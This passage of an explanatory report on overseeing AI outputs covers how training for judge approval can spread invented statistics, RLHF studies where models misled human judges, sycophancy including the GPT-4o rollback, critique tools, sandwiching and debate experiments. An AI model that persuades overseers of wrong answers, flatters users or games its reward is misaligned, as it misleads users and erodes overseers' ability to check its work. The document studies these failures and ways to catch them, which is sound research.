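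Choosing the specialist at random is just as important. If the developer asked a heart specialist whenever the model diagnosed a heart condition, every no would rule out the model's answer, *q* would be 1, and the formula would give an accuracy of −200%. A developer who chose specialists this way would need to use the share of yeses instead, which is the model's accuracy. This is more precise for testing one model, with a margin of about 3 points for 800 patients. But the specialists could guess what the model had answered, which risks anchoring, and the developer would have to ask them again whenever a new model gave different answers, whereas answers to random questions can be used to test any number of models.

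The method also assumes that the list contains the right option, that only one option is right and that the specialists' fields don't overlap. These are close to the conditions that made grammar convenient, so the method helps more with questions too broad for one expert than with open-ended outputs. Yin and colleagues suggest turning some open-ended problems into lists. When a large program fails, for instance, the engineer responsible for each component could say whether the fault lies there. This works if one component is at fault. But many failures come from two components that each work correctly alone, and in those cases every engineer could truthfully say no.

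## Outputs trained to win the judge's approval

Choosing whichever output a judge rates highest favours outputs that the judge overrates, so some of the choices will be mistakes. A system trained on these choices can learn to produce more outputs that the judge overrates.

### The best of sixteen

Suppose a candidate's judged quality is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with an average of zero. The best estimate of the candidate's true quality is then

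true quality = judged quality × V_true / (V_true + V_error)

where *V* is the variance, a measure of how much the candidates differ. The fraction is the share of the variation in judged quality that is real.

If true quality and the judge's error each have a variance of 1, judged quality has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's judged quality is about 2.5 above the mean. Half of the variance in judged quality comes from true quality, so about 1.25 of that lead is true quality and the rest is the judge's error. A judge who made no errors would pick a candidate whose true quality was about 1.77 above the mean.

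Selection still helps in this case, and it helps more when there are more candidates. The highest-rated of 1,000 candidates has an average judged quality of 4.6 but an average true quality of 2.3, so the developer overestimates the gain.

The judge overestimates the chosen output by more as a system improves and its candidates become more alike. If the variance of true quality falls to 0.25 while the judge's errors stay the same, the output it picks from 16 has a judged quality of 2.0, a fifth lower than before, and a true quality of 0.4, two-thirds lower.

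### When training seeks out the judge's mistakes

The formula assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to what is in the candidate output. In practice, features such as a confident tone often cause errors, and a system can learn to reproduce those features.

Suppose one output in a hundred contains an invented statistic, and the judge always prefers an output that has one. In a set of 16 candidates, at least one has an invented statistic 15% of the time, so 15% of the winners have one. If the developer trains the system until its outputs resemble the winners, 15% of its outputs will contain an invented statistic. In the second round, 92% of the winners have one, and in the third, practically all of them do.

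While the habit of inventing statistics spreads, selection does little to improve true quality. In the second round, typically only two or three of the 16 candidates contain an invented statistic, and the rest have no chance of winning. Once every candidate contains one, it no longer affects the choice, and comparing current outputs doesn't reveal that the habit has spread. All of this can happen without the system intending to deceive.

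In real training, few tricks always work, and a reward model usually stands in for the judge. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) considers a similar procedure, in which software draws several answers and returns the one with the highest reward. It defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the request reveals that belief.

### An experiment with human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human preferences, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They describe their work as the first systematic study of this effect when developers don't intend it.

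In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or word pieces, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges, all native English speakers, had three minutes to consult the passage and decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the reference tests for its problem, of which there were 34 on average.

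Judges earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and nobody saw the same question twice.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, judges usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so this was a reasonable imitation of how they worked.

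| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' accuracy before training | 57.1% | 59.2% | 68.7% |
| Judges' accuracy after training | 41.5% | 51.8% | 54.3% |
| False acceptances before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False acceptances after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

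Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely changed. With the specific reward, the judges ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Wen and colleagues counted false acceptances only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions cannot explain the increase in false acceptances.

The judges put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes for the reading task in both conditions. For programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of judges made more mistakes after the training, depending on the task and reward, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people.

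The judges' comments help explain what training changed. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so judges relied more on tests. One of its programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

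Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the gold standard. These models became more accurate, and false acceptances rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

The researchers tested a technical safeguard, a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify flawed programs. It did little better than chance on the programs in this study, although it had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

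### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute the study. They examined the code and found that the software cut the text off after a few hundred tokens, so the reading model usually received only a small part of the passage. They estimate that this left 86% to 88% of examples without enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

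When the critics reran the original training with the general reward, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model, gave both it and the reward model the full passage, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed near 50%.

The critics attribute the original result to the missing text, but their follow-up test only partly supports this. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the choice of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered.

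Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on LessWrong. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The critics object that the team's paper presents its training as standard practice but mentions neither limitation.

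The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still stands, and the critics did not repeat that part of the study. They examined only one of the three training set-ups in full. In programming, they found that the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result.

The experiment is therefore good evidence about what can happen when neither the system nor its judge has the information to tell right from wrong, but weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. The rerun doesn't prove safety either, since 28% of the model's answers were still wrong and nobody tested how convincing those were.

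### Fewer errors that are harder to see

In a newer experiment, *More Powerful, Less Verifiable*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied the errors that remain after a model has improved. They used models that answer questions about images. Such models sometimes hallucinate, describing things the image doesn't show. Anyone can see that a cloudy sky isn't "clear and cloudless", but it may be hard to tell from a photograph whether a boat is wooden.

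Pang and colleagues measured this difficulty by asking 65 volunteers to judge whether statements matched images. Five people saw each item and had 20 seconds to answer. The researchers called a false statement obvious if at least four of the five judged it correctly. They called it elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the median response time was over 12 seconds. The final collection has 1,114 obvious items, 715 elusive ones and 899 without hallucinations.

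The researchers then trained three models on this material. One version of the training rewarded only correct answers. Another also penalised wrong answers according to how difficult people had found the item. If *a* is the share of volunteers who judged the item correctly, the reward is, apart from a scaling factor,

1 for a right answer, and −λ(1 − a) for a wrong one

A mistake that everyone would catch adds no extra penalty, while one that four out of five people would miss adds a penalty of 0.8λ. The software raises λ when there are too many hard-to-check errors and lowers it when there are few.

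Ten people also tried to spot hallucinations in image descriptions by one of the models, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. They judged 100 faulty descriptions from each version of the model without knowing which version had written them.

| | Before training | Accuracy only | Accuracy and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy, all questions | 60.7% | 77.3% | 79.0% |
| Model's accuracy, obvious items | 53.4% | 80.6% | 82.0% |
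| Model's accuracy, elusive items | 32.7% | 56.8% | 65.1% |
| Hallucinations that people detected | 70.0% | 60.0% | 77.2% |
| Average time per judgement, in seconds | 12.4 | 13.2 | 11.8 |

Training for accuracy alone improved the model's performance but made its remaining errors harder to catch. People detected 70% of hallucinations before this training and 60% after it. When training included the penalty, they detected 77%.

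Part of the drop in detection could come from the easy errors disappearing first, even if the model never learned to mislead anyone. Training for accuracy alone removed 58% of the model's errors on obvious items but only 36% of those on elusive ones. If the test questions had the same mix as the whole collection, elusive items would account for 48% of the errors before training and 59% afterwards.

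Improving a model can also be worthwhile even if people then catch a smaller share of its errors. As a rough illustration, suppose the detection rates for descriptions also applied to the question set. A person checking 100 answers would miss about 12 errors before training, 9 after accuracy-only training, and about 5 after training with the penalty. The person is better off with the improved model, but has less reason to trust a check that finds nothing wrong.

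The human test was small and used a different set of 100 errors from each version, so the drop from 70% to 60% could partly reflect which errors the researchers picked. The 17-point gap between the two training methods is stronger evidence. The penalty also raised all three models' accuracy on elusive items by 6 to 10 percentage points over accuracy-only training.

The penalty requires a gold standard for identifying wrong answers. It also requires volunteers to show beforehand which items are hard to check. This is feasible for photographs but much harder for research or large programs, where perhaps nobody knows which errors people are missing.

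### Length, confidence and agreement

Training can exploit only features that sway judges, so developers need to know what those are. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers rate the overall quality of models' answers while a separate group marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, although they can matter more to the user.

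Hosking and colleagues then instructed models to answer either cautiously or assertively, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, although the researchers found fewer.

Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), but this doesn't show that a confident tone caused the high scores, because better answers may also sound more confident. The comparison with the researchers' own labels is stronger evidence of bias, because it shows that tone affected which errors people noticed.

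The effect of an output's length on judges is hard to separate from the effect of its quality. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared outputs that researchers had designed to differ in quality. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, and people preferred it 66.9% of the time. Always picking the longer output would have identified the better one far more often than the judges did. Twelve judges later repeated 300 comparisons after the researchers had reversed which output was longer. Even this cannot fully isolate the effect of length, because rewriting an answer to a new length can change its quality.

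The preference for longer responses varies in size. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that people's chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In *PRIMEAPE*, people preferred longer responses most often in Hindi, choosing them in 85.6% of comparisons for relevance. Model judges also favor longer responses. When people called a comparison a tie and a model judge did not, the model picked the longer response 68.7% of the time.

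Correcting for one feature can also push training toward another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the most likely replacements for length. It also cites evidence that two methods of reducing length bias made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on requests where people wanted the longer answer.

People prefer agreeable responses less strongly than the usual account of sycophancy implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade how much responses in three collections of human choices validated what the user had said. In HH-RLHF, people chose the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment,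 a collection from five countries.

Some of this preference is reasonable, because users are often right. A clearer test is what people choose when the user has made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, people in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, but people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of judges matter, since people in Chatbot Arena picked answers for themselves, while those in Community Alignment may have thought more about values.

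A modest preference can have a large effect after training. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable response won 59% of comparisons, excluding ties. A person making one choice might hardly notice this preference, but training can apply it to every answer the system writes. It is also much easier for the system to agree with the user than to find a better answer.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

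The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The ratings may therefore not have been the only cause of the problem, although OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

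OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

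OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had changed the model's standing instructions in response to the model's behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised changes to training and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

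Unlike hired judges, users rate answers about their own lives and opinions, often with no instructions to check anything, so flattery can sway them more easily. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had already reported that training on simulated users' feedback could produce harmful behaviour, and that the models' private reasoning became distorted to justify whatever the training rewarded. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept this danger but doubt how far it extends to ordinary training with hired judges.

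### Warning signs in the numbers

Approval can rise because a system is right more often or because judges accept more of its mistakes. If *a* is accuracy, *g* is how often judges accept a correct output and *f* is how often they accept a wrong one, then

approval = a·g + (1 − a)·f

In the invented example below, two kinds of training start from the same system and produce the same approval.

| | Before training | More accurate | More persuasive |
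|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Correct outputs accepted | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Approval | 65% | 75% | 75% |

A developer who records only approval cannot tell the last two columns apart. The main warning sign is that approval rises while audited accuracy stays flat. In an audit, experts with no time limit, or tests that the system has not trained on, check a random sample of outputs from each version. With 400 outputs per version, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy between two versions is about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the two columns but too large to detect a small change.

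The other sign is that judges accept more planted errors. Planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, so each version of the system needs new ones, and the wrong outputs found in each audit are a good source. The developer can mix them with ordinary outputs, give them to judges who haven't seen them, and compare the share the judges catch with the share caught for the previous version.

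A rising rate of false acceptances can have more than one cause. The system may only have stopped making obvious mistakes, as in the image experiment, but then audited accuracy should have improved too. If accuracy is flat and judges miss more errors, the developer has much stronger grounds to suspect that training has rewarded persuasion. Tracking how long the outputs are and how confident they sound may then help show what changed.

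## Giving the judge sources, critiques or a debate

A developer can help judges catch errors by showing them the text an answer came from, a list of possible flaws, or a debate between two systems that defend different answers. This help can save time and raise accuracy, but it can also be wrong, and judges who rely on it too much may accept errors they would have caught without it.

### Source texts and explanations

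Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, compared three ways of helping people check a language model's answers. The model had extracted five fields, such as the study's location and main finding, from each of three articles about threatened animals. The researchers replaced some answers with false ones, so about 30% of what people saw was wrong. For example, one article reported that leaving carrion out for predators cut their raids on capercaillie nests from 53% to 22%. In the false version, breeding success rose 35% and sightings of predators fell 70%.

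The 162 participants were members of the public who each judged 15 answers. One group had the full article. A second group saw only the three paragraphs that a standard search formula ranked closest in wording to the answer. The third group saw only a language model's explanation. The researchers told this group that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was correct or not, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. The model sometimes objected to a false answer anyway.

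| | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement, in seconds | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

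The rates for wrong and right answers are estimates, calculated from the two rows above by assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Irons and colleagues confirm that people with explanations caught significantly fewer wrong answers than either other group.

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, and a developer who looked only at that row might choose the explanations because they were fastest. People with explanations accepted nearly everything, which reduces accuracy only slightly when most answers are right. If half the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been 69% with explanations and 82% with either the article or the paragraphs. If only 5% had been wrong, accuracy would have been highest with explanations, at 95%, even though people would still have accepted most of the wrong answers.

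Participants trusted the AI that had written the answers more when they were given explanations, but they did not trust the explanations themselves more than the article or the paragraphs. The share of answers accepted varied more between groups for lists and summaries than for short facts such as a location. People with the full article judged the longer answers more accurately than people with explanations. Those with paragraphs tended to reject longer answers too often, perhaps because three paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm them.

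An explainer instructed to defend every answer is close to a worst case, and one that looked for faults might have done better. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations arguing both for and against a claim reduced people's over-reliance but did not eliminate it. Their participants also had no stake in the data, and professionals might have read the explanations more sceptically.

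### Critiques of summaries and code

A critique gives the judge reasons to reject an answer. It can help even a competent judge, because confirming a flaw is often quicker than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. A model's summary set the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique identified the setting as a video game, which a reader can confirm from the last line, where the king turns out to be "Minecraft Steve".

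Researchers at OpenAI asked workers to list as many flaws as they could in summaries of this kind. The summaries came from a model, from people writing honestly, or from people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot. In half the conditions, workers also saw eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

With this help, workers found about 50% more flaws. They found the deliberate ones 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. They took slightly longer, mainly because they had more to write down. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%, so without help they would have passed many flawed summaries.

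The people who had written the misleading summaries considered 71% of the assisted workers' critiques valid, about the same as the 73% for unassisted workers. Workers wrote more critiques with help, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. Most of the additional flaws found with help were minor, and assisted workers still missed more than half of the deliberate flaws.

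A critic can only help with flaws that it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared a model's ability to generate answers, to discriminate between good and bad ones, and to critique them. They measured all three by the quality of the resulting answers:

1. For generation, they took the average quality of the model's answers.
2. For discrimination, the model wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers kept the one it rated less likely to contain a flaw.
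3. For critique, the model criticised both answers, and the researchers kept the one whose critique people considered less serious.

On the summaries, the model's own ratings led to better answers than its critiques did, and larger models did not narrow the gap. On addition problems and school reading questions, the critiques worked better. When the ratings work better, the model can apparently tell that an answer is worse even when it does not name a flaw that people accept. A judge should therefore not treat the absence of criticism as approval. This gap does not prove that the model is hiding anything, since it might recognise a careless writer's style without knowing of any particular mistake.

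McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to comment on programs that ChatGPT had written. One program was supposed to open only files in the folder "/safedir", and it checked whether a file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT warned that files in a folder such as "/safedir2" would also pass the check.

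The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into working answers and describe each one, so that reviews could be checked against known bugs. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the programs, spending about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did, even though the selection favoured bugs that earlier critics had missed. On naturally occurring bugs, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

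McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. Much of CriticGPT's advantage therefore came from commenting on more things. But longer critiques also contained more trivial complaints and more bugs that did not exist. The software handled this by sampling 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

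reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

A higher λ gives longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also raise more false alarms. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

The study is good evidence that critiques reduce false acceptances. But since all the programs in these tests had known bugs, it cannot show how often an invented bug would lead a judge to reject correct code.

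Both critics are now old, and GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 on Hard2Verify suggests that newer models are better at finding errors. No human judges took part in that test, so it doesn't show what people will do when a stronger critic is wrong. Saunders's workers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, and the participants who saw explanations in 2026 were just as ready to accept what a model said.

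### Testing judges who know less than the model

A judge who can read the passage or run the code can check a critique. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is an experimental design for cases where the judge lacks the necessary knowledge. The name describes the model's position between two groups of people. Non-experts use the model, without help from experts, to do a task they could not do reliably alone. Experts then mark the results so that researchers can find out when the non-experts were fooled. The non-experts stand in for future overseers of systems that know more than any person.

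Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version at Anthropic in 2022. Participants could question a chat assistant as they liked before answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exams. Others came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes, although the stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Answer keys and published estimates replaced live experts.

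| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, answers combined | 78% | 86% |
| Estimate for experts | 90% | 94% |

People working with the assistant did better than people or the assistant alone, partly because they learned when to doubt it. Some asked it for facts and definitions before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer would not anchor them. Others restarted the conversation for each option and asked whether it was true or false, which exposed contradictions. For the stories, people asked for quotations they could look up.

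The experiment reported results from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who scored 84% or 89% without help, well above the model. Excluding them makes sense in a test of non-experts, but it removes the people the assistant was least likely to help. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which real overseers would not.

Confidence rose faster than accuracy on the exam questions. Average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, and combined answers with the maximum confidence of 99% were right 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted a plausible false claim because they could not check it. In a debate, a second expert has a reason to challenge such a claim.

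### Why debates use two answers

In a debate, two experts defend opposing answers and a judge who knows less picks one. When exactly one of the two answers is right, a successful attack on either supports the other, so each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims. The judge's confidence can also be the reward for training both debaters, since more confidence in one answer means less in the other. Debate depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

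Before a debate on an open-ended question, someone has to supply two answers. If both are wrong, the debate only establishes which is easier to defend. In the 2023 slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman proposes letting the judge decline to support either side when neither makes a convincing case.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate on hard questions from QuALITY, using human debaters, most of them from New York University's student debate team. Both debaters had read the story each question was about, but the judge had not. Debaters could quote short extracts, which software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

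The researchers compared debate with what they call consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter and revealed 3.5% of the story on average.

Judges gave a probability for each answer. If *p* is the probability they gave to the right one and *t* is how many times they chose to continue, their score was

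log2(p) − 0.05t

A judge who stops at once and reports 50% scores −1. Reporting 90% scores about −0.15 if the judge is right and −3.3 if wrong. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. With one expert, then, they did worse on average than if they had stopped at once and reported 50%, although they chose the right answer nearly three times out of four. They lost points by asking for more rounds and by being too confident when they were wrong.

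The same study found no advantage for debate when GPT-4 replaced the experts. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 used fewer quotations than the students, often repeated them, and responded poorly to its opponent's points. It was also bad at defending a falsehood, so an opponent had little to add. Judges rejected the wrong answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for it alone, but only 60% of the time when a person did.

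Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, obtained a better result with language models. Their debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. For each argument, the software generated 16 versions and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. Each debate lasted three rounds, with a transcript of at most 900 words. The final test used 47 QuALITY questions and 21 judges, who gave 953 judgements.

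| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy | Question and answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo, most persuasive of 16 arguments | 88% | 78% | 60% |

The 60% figure comes from a separate set of 24 questions. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. In both studies, the consultant is deliberately wrong half the time, unlike a normal assistant. The ten-point advantage therefore measures how well an opponent protects the judge from a misleading expert, and the improvement over an honest but imperfect assistant could be smaller.

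Better arguments probably explain only part of the difference between the two studies of language models. Debate still beat consultancy in an early trial where Khan and colleagues used ordinary GPT-4 without choosing among arguments. The format may also have mattered. In the earlier study's debates between people, a quarter of the judges who were misled had stopped after one round, before either debater could reply. A fixed length of three rounds prevents this. Alicia Parrish and colleagues had already reported in two 2022 papers that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions.

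Judges in Khan's debates most often made mistakes because the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations, which contributed to 67% of the errors. In consultancies, 74% of the errors involved a judge who could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. A more skilful debater could avoid the first kind of error, but a more skilful consultant would make the second kind more common.

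When Khan and colleagues made the experts more persuasive, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, accuracy rose in debates and fell in consultancies. The debate result is encouraging because training for a judge's approval can otherwise reward misleading outputs. But the experts had no further training for this test. The software picked the most persuasive of several arguments or had a model revise arguments in response to critiques. The models had also been through earlier training that favours honesty. Debaters that had practised deception over many rounds of training might find tactics that these did not.

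### Time, accuracy and mistaken helpers

The experiments use different tasks and baselines, so the methods cannot be ranked by the size of their gains. The methods can still be compared by what the judge has to do and by what happens when the help is misleading.

| Help | Time | Accuracy | When the help is wrong or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved paragraphs | 13 seconds less per answer than with the article | No clear change | People accept about 19% of wrong answers, compared with 26% with the article |
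| Model's explanation | 20 seconds less per answer than with the article | No clear change overall | People accept about 59% of wrong answers |
| Critiques of summaries | Slightly more, on a task of up to ten minutes | Deliberate flaws found rise from 27% to 45% | Invalid criticisms rise from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary |
| Chat assistant | Same five-minute limit for stories | Rises from 49% to 77% on stories and from 57% to 75% on exams | On exams, 19% of the most confident combined answers are wrong |
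| One human consultant | About four rounds of discussion | 74% | Judges accept the wrong answer 40% of the time when the consultant defends it |
| Debate between models | At least nine minutes per judgement | 88%, compared with 60% for the question alone | One debater is always wrong, and judges side with that debater 12% of the time |

The nine minutes for debate is an estimate from Khan's total of more than 1,000 hours for 6,476 judgements, which include consultancies. It is less than the 15 to 30 minutes needed to read a story, but far longer than a glance at an explanation. The estimate leaves out the work of generating the arguments.

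Help seems safest when it directs the judge to something the helper did not write. A retrieved paragraph may be irrelevant, but it is a real part of the article. A judge can compare a comment on a line of code with the line itself. Khan's debates relied on quotations in the same way, and 81% of the judges who filled in a questionnaire said they based their decisions mostly on the quotations. Compared with debates that had both arguments and quotations, GPT-4 Turbo was a less accurate judge when debaters could only argue and a more accurate one when they could only quote. This suggests that the arguments mainly helped the debater who was wrong.

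### From stories to specialist work

Questions about stories are convenient for these experiments because the answers are known, so researchers can count every mistake. Judges rarely have an opinion in advance because the stories are fictional, and researchers can make anyone a non-expert by withholding the text. The results are reasonable evidence about whether people can choose correctly when someone else decides what they see.

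Debates about stories are much weaker evidence about specialist work, because the judge of a story lacks only information that anyone who can read English could get from the text. Someone judging a chemical synthesis may have the complete report and still not understand why one step would fail. Quotations from the report don't provide that understanding, and each debater can give an account that sounds consistent. Khan and colleagues warn that without verifiable evidence, a debater could invent a version of events in which the wrong answer is right. They suggest that debates about mathematics or physics might need simulations or experimental data instead of quotations.

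Specialist evidence is also scattered across many papers, and some of it was never written down. Bowman therefore argued for testing debate on GPQA, a set of questions written by people with doctoral-level training in biology, physics or chemistry. Another specialist in the same field can answer them, but a scientist from a different field finds them hard even after tens of minutes with a search engine. In 2023, GPT-4 with search answered only 39% of them correctly, so a full test needed better debaters. Models have since improved enough for that test, but it is still unclear whether the judge can follow their arguments.

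The simplest correct argument for an answer may be too complicated for any judge to follow. Michael and colleagues hope that a judge would then at least report being unsure. But their judges were sometimes overconfident, even with short stories and genuine quotations. When judges of debates between people were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time.
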